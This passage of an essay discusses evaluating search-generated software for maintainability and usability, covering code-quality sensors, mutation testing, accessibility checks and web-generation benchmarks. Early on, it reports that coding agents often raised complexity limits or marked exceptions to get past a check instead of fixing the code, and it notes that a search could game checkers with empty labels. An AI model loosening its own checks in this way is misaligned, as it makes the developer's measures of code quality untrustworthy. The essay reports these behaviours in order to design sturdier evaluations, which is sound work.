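The fast checks worked best within single files. Limits on function length led the agents to break up large functions, often usefully. But the agents also created chains of tiny interface components that passed long lists of values to one another, which moved some of the complexity instead of removing it.

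When a limit seemed unreasonable, an agent could raise it slightly or mark an exception. The agents often raised the complexity limit, although they suggested good simplifications when the developer pressed them. The developer later noticed that this check had no message telling the agents to raise the limit only in exceptional cases, and also found the list of exceptions a good place to start a review. In a search, such limits belong outside the editable code, like the GPU memory limit in the model-placement task.

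Dependency rules control which parts of a program may use which others. Under one rule, the code that fetched data from outside services could not use the layer above it. The agents broke such rules a few times and then corrected themselves. They also created folders that no rule covered, until the developer required every new file to go in a known folder.

Raw counts of connections between files were less useful. A language model that saw only these counts flagged two heavily used files that the developer had created on purpose. A model given the code itself and detailed instructions about good structure identified the purpose of both files and found more serious problems. Three parts of the program contained almost identical code for handling requests. The program also passed the same few values, including a date range, separately through every layer, which is why an earlier change to how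 users chose dates had touched more than 40 files.

That number is a direct sign of poor maintainability, and it takes no extra work to record once somebody has made the change. The review was less repeatable, since a second run found a problem that the first had missed. It also has the biases of any language-model judge.

The developer used mutation testing to check whether the program's own tests would catch faults introduced by later changes. One file had 100% line coverage, but the tests missed 13 faults planted in it because a broad test ran the code without checking its results. A candidate that comes with tests should therefore get credit for the faults they catch, not for the number of tests or their coverage. All these observations come from one developer and one application, and there was no version built without the sensors for comparison.

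### Auditing a cheap score with real changes

A search can use cheap signals to choose finalists and then test whether the finalists are really easier to change. Such an audit could work as follows:

1. Before the search, collect several later requirements and write tests for them. Old requests from the project's history are a good source. Keep all of them out of the search.
2. Give the same agent a fresh copy of each finalist and one requirement at a time. Do the same with the program in use today.
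3. Record whether the new tests pass, whether the old ones still pass, how many files and lines changed, and what the attempt cost.
4. Check whether the finalists with better cheap scores were easier to change.

A program that places language models on GPUs might need to support a cluster whose GPUs have different amounts of memory, or to keep two particular models apart. For either requirement, Engram's 456-line algorithm for Prism might need edits to several placement rules, while the original 45 lines might need only one edit.

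GPT-5.5 averaged $1.51 per attempt on SlopCodeBench. At that rate, testing ten finalists on five changes, with three attempts at each change, would cost about $227. Testing 1,000 candidates once on each of the same changes would cost $7,550, and the search could then start adapting to those changes.

Fifteen attempts per finalist are too few for a precise ranking. If the true success rate is 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 13 percentage points, as much as the largest gap Patel and colleagues found. Distinguishing two programs with a gap that size would take roughly 120 attempts on each. The audit is better at detecting large differences, or at showing that the cheap score has no visible relationship with the results across the finalists. The size and cost of the edits can also help distinguish programs, because they differ even when every attempt succeeds.

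The audit is most worthwhile when the search used the low-compute score to select candidates, when people expect to keep the program for years, or when the winning program is much longer than the one it replaces. Since an agent may struggle with different code than a person does, a developer who will maintain the program should also make one or two of the changes by hand and record how long they take.

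For a small program that nobody edits, it may take less effort to discard the code and run the search again when requirements change. People then have to update the evaluator, so its tests and scoring rules need to be easy to change.

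## Usability: scoring interfaces with people, agents and screenshots

Usability concerns the people who use a program, unlike maintainability, which concerns the people who change it. ISO/IEC define usability by how well particular users complete their tasks, so the same page can be usable for one group and unusable for another.

### A checkout page that passes its tests

Suppose a program search generates checkout pages for an online shop. When a customer enters an expired card, one candidate refuses the payment and shows a small red icon beside the date:

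```html
<span class="error-icon" title="This card has expired"></span>
```

A customer with a mouse can read the message by pointing at the icon, but a keyboard user can't, because the Tab key never reaches it. A screen reader, software that reads pages aloud to blind people, will probably skip the message too, because the page does not mark it as an alert. When keyboard and screen reader users press "Pay", nothing seems to happen.

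Every function still works. The page accepts valid cards, rejects expired ones and contains the right error text. Different evaluators would probably reach different verdicts:

| Evaluator | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| Functional tests | The page rejects the card and the message is in the code |
| Automatic accessibility check | No fault, especially if it runs before the error appears |
| People choosing between two pages | A neat design, if they try only a valid card |
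| Agent that operates the page | The order goes through with a valid card |
| Judge that sees screenshots | An unexplained red icon, if a screenshot shows the error |
| Observed keyboard and screen-reader users | They can't tell why the payment failed |

### What automatic accessibility checks cover

Accessibility checkers apply fixed rules to a page, and some of these rules are exact. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard, require ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 with its background. The ratio is

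(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 to 1. White has a brightness of 1 and a common light grey about 0.32, so grey text on a white page has a ratio of about 2.8 and fails.

Other rules only detect that something is missing. A checker can detect that a text box has no label, but not whether an existing label makes sense, so "Field 1" would pass. A search that minimised the number of warnings could give every picture the description "image", which would pass the check without telling users what the pictures show. A failed check is usually a good reason to reject or repair a page, but a clean report only means that the checker found none of the faults its rules cover.

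For the checkout page, an engineer can write a more specific test. It enters an expired card using only the keyboard, then requires the page to display the message as text and mark it as an alert:

```html
<p role="alert">This card has expired. Please use another card.</p>
```

The general checker should also run again at this point, since many faults appear only after the user has done something.

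### WebDev Arena: choosing between two websites

People can judge qualities that no rule describes. LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, which opened in December 2024, collects their judgments on a large scale. A visitor asks for an application, such as a chess game, and two anonymous language models each build one. The visitor tries both and votes for the better one or declares a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the same kind of blind vote for text answers.

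LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. On the scale familiar from chess, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* of 9 January 2026, the top model, from Anthropic, had a rating of 1511 and the second, from OpenAI, had 1481. The formula gives the first model a 54% chance of winning a vote between them. The leaderboard lists margins of error of 10 and 17 points, so the real gap could easily be 10 points (51%) or 50 points (57%).

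A search could rate candidate pages the same way, but it would need many votes to tell similar ones apart. If 54% of people prefer one page, an evaluator needs roughly 1,000 votes to have an 80% chance of showing that the preference is real.

The votes mostly record first impressions. Voters can click around, but nobody gives them a task to finish, and they may not resemble the application's future users. Broken applications also affect the ratings. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that voters still see applications with errors, and LMArena reports that voters rated both applications as bad in 18% of votes. Many votes came from the site's own sample prompts. Removing duplicates cut the total from 103,096 to 61,473 but hardly changed the ranking.

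In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge 100 of the arena's pairs again. The experts matched the original vote in 53% of cases, or 77% excluding ties. Part of the disagreement came from the task itself, because the experts agreed with each other only 65% of the time. Their agreement rose to 92% on 50 pairs where they had a checklist of yes-or-no requirements.

### WebGen-Bench: an agent tries each function

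*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a website does what its description requires. The benchmark has 101 descriptions and 647 tests. Each test pairs an operation with an expected result. For a site where people advertise their skills, one test is to search for a particular skill, and the results should show users who have it.

The sites can have any layout, so a fixed script might not find the search box. A language-model agent operates the site instead, using screenshots. It may interact with the site up to 15 times, then answers yes, no or partial. A partial success counts as half:

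accuracy = (yes + 0.5 × partial) / all tests.

The best general model in the original experiments, DeepSeek-R1, scored 27.8%. People need at least a minute per test, so testing one model's sites by hand would take almost 11 hours and cost about $378.

Lu, Yang and colleagues did this for three models to check the agent. The agent's answers matched the human testers' on 86% to 94% of tests. Most tests failed, which made high agreement easier to reach. On the sites with 94% agreement, an evaluator that always answered "no" would have agreed with people 70% of the time.

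Li, Zheng and colleagues measured such errors more directly with 502 tests of whether a page supports a given function. Their agent recognised only 70% of the working functions, often because it failed to operate the page. GPT-4.1, which read the code without running it, recognised 90% but also approved more functions that did not work than the agent did. Each was right on about 75% of the tests.

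These false rejects accumulate when a page has to pass several tests. If a page has six working functions and the agent has a 70% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, the page passes all six tests only about 12% of the time. Newer agents should do better, but an evaluator should still retry a failed test before rejecting a page.

WebGen-Bench measures whether an agent can complete an operation, which doesn't show that a person can. The agent has exact instructions and will not give up in frustration. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) adds that real customers rarely describe a site so completely in advance, and usually explain what they want over several rounds. Lu, Yang and colleagues also included accessibility in the prompt used to draft WebGen-Bench's tests, but none of the finished test categories covers it.

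### ArtifactsBench: screenshots and a checklist

Tencent's Hunyuan team (2025), in *ArtifactsBench*, use a language model that can process images as the judge. The benchmark has 1,825 tasks, including websites, games and simulations. The evaluation works as follows:

1. A browser runs the program in isolation and takes screenshots before, during and after a scripted interaction.
2. The judge receives the screenshots, the task, the model's full answer with its code, and a checklist written for that task.
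3. The judge scores ten items, five that concern appearance and interaction and five that concern the code.

To validate the judge, engineers scored six models' answers to 280 tasks without seeing its scores. For each pair of answers to the same task, the researchers checked whether the judge and the engineers preferred the same one. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge:

| What the judge saw | Agreement with engineers |
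|---|---|
| Screenshots without the answer | 75% |
| Answer without screenshots | 79% |
| Answer and one screenshot | 87% |
| Answer and three screenshots | 91% |

The choice of judge mattered as much as the evidence. With a smaller open model, agreement was 71% even with three screenshots.

The Tencent team also reports 94.4% consistency between its ranking of models and WebDev Arena's. A ranking of models averages over many tasks, so errors on single pages can cancel out. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the scores can guide a search, which has to choose between versions of one page.

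Li, Zheng and colleagues found much weaker judges on such single comparisons. The best one agreed with experts on 70% of 654 pairs, compared with 85% for human judges. These pairs included ties, which are hard to predict, and the judges did not have a checklist for each task. With screenshots alone, the best judge's agreement fell to 61%. The automated judges also took requirements too literally. One task required a row for rating a "Demonstration", and the page labelled the row "Presentation". People accepted the page, but the language model and the agent rejected it.

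Three screenshots also show only a small part of how a page behaves. The Tencent team acknowledges that the screenshots may miss faults in long, multi-step tasks. On the checkout page, they would show the red icon only if the script entered an expired card, and they can't show what a screen reader would read aloud.

### Can simulated users replace people?

A simulated user is a language model that acts as a person with a certain age, background and goal. It might reveal confusion that a judge or a testing agent would miss. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that simulated users are useful for rehearsing a study but unreliable for predicting its results.

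Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants in 12 real first-click studies, in which people see a picture of a page and click where they would begin a task. The studies covered 45 tasks and 3,431 participants. The model's most popular choice matched people's on 71% of the tasks. But the overall pattern of clicks differed significantly on 53%, and the simulated users clicked on an average of 5.4 parts of the page, compared with 9.0 for people.

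The less popular clicks often reveal a problem. Suppose 60 of 100 customers click "Checkout", 25 click "Saved items" by mistake and 15 click elsewhere. A simulation that sends 95 of them to "Checkout" gets the top choice right but hides the confusing label. Kuric and colleagues repeatedly found that the model gave most of its clicks to one element related to the wording of the task, and did not reproduce people's misunderstandings of similar labels.

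The simulation was no better at predicting satisfaction. On multiple-choice questions after the tasks, its most common answer matched people's only half the time, and its ratings clustered near the top of the scale whatever the question. More detailed personas and a newer model, GPT-5.2, did not meaningfully improve the results. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which runs a platform for testing with real people, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They also measured only clicks and opinions, not the share of usability problems that a simulation finds.

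*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about conversations with customer-service agents, based on participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The evidence is more favourable for using simulated participants to plan studies. *UXAgent* (2025) describes simulated participants that browse a site and explain their actions. Researchers who tried the system said the behaviour was "not like real humans", but found the data very helpful for revising their studies. A second paper on the system, also titled *UXAgent* (2025), presents it as a way to rehearse a study before running it with real participants.

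### When a better-looking page works worse

WebGen-Bench shows that appearance and function can rank programs in opposite orders. These results are for two models with the same agent software, Bolt.diy:

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance out of 5, graded by people | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on design tests | 52.0% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy on functional tests | 17.1% | 21.1% |
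| Overall accuracy, tested by people | 26.0% | 30.1% |

A search that selected for appearance would choose Claude's sites, although fewer of their functions worked.

Selection could make the conflict worse by rewarding changes that improve a screenshot but make the interface harder to use. On a checkout page, these could include replacing an error message with a smaller icon, changing black text to a more elegant pale grey, or replacing the labels above the boxes with hints inside them that disappear when the customer starts typing. Each change might raise a visual score while making mistakes more likely or harder to correct.

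Appearance can still be a useful filter. Lu, Yang and colleagues trained a model on 600 generated sites that had scored at least 3 out of 5 for appearance, and its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 38.2%. They did not train a model on unfiltered sites for comparison, so the filter may explain little of the gain. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) combined visual feedback with an agent's tests of the site. This raised accuracy from 26.4% to 51.9% and appearance from 3.0 to 3.9, so accuracy and appearance need not conflict when the search measures both. However, WebGen-Bench scored these sites with similar methods, so people using the sites may see smaller gains.

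### A sequence of checks for a search

No single method is both fast enough for thousands of pages and close enough to real use. A staged evaluation, like AlphaEvolve's cascade, can use each where it is most informative:

| Stage | Candidates | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility and task checks | All | Reject or repair pages with specific faults |
| Visual judging | About 50 that passed | Choose which working pages to develop or shortlist |
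| Observed users | Two or three finalists | Decide whether people can use the page and what to fix |

**Automatic checks** should cover error states as well as the successful path. Scripts are faster and more repeatable than agents. They can find controls by the labels a screen reader would announce, such as "Card number", so a page without proper labels fails automatically. The task description has to specify these labels, or the scripts will reject good pages that use other words. An agent can retry the tests a script couldn't complete.

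**Visual judging** works better when the judge compares pages than when it scores each one separately. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, comparing two pages raised agreement with experts by more than 8 percentage points on average. Comparing every pair among 50 pages would take 1,225 comparisons, but 250 are enough to estimate Bradley-Terry ratings if each page is compared with ten others. The judge should see the error messages and a phone-sized version of each page, and it should rank only pages that have passed the task checks.

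**Observed users** work without help on a task such as buying a gift with a card that turns out to have expired. The observer records whether they finish, how long they take, where they go wrong and how they rate the experience. Simulated users can help find unclear instructions beforehand.

A small test can reveal common problems. If a problem affects a third of customers, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five randomly chosen participants will meet it. But if 2% of customers use a screen reader, a group of five will include one of them only about 10% of the time. The shop therefore has to recruit screen-reader and keyboard users deliberately, and have them use their usual equipment in the test.

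Five participants are too few to estimate how often people succeed. Even if all five complete the purchase, the true completion rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. Choosing between two similar finalists requires a larger test, or a trial in which the shop randomly assigns real customers to one page or the other and compares completed orders. If participants get stuck on every finalist, the shop should reject all the finalists, turn the problems into new automatic checks and run the search again. The next test needs new participants, since the old ones have learned how the page works.
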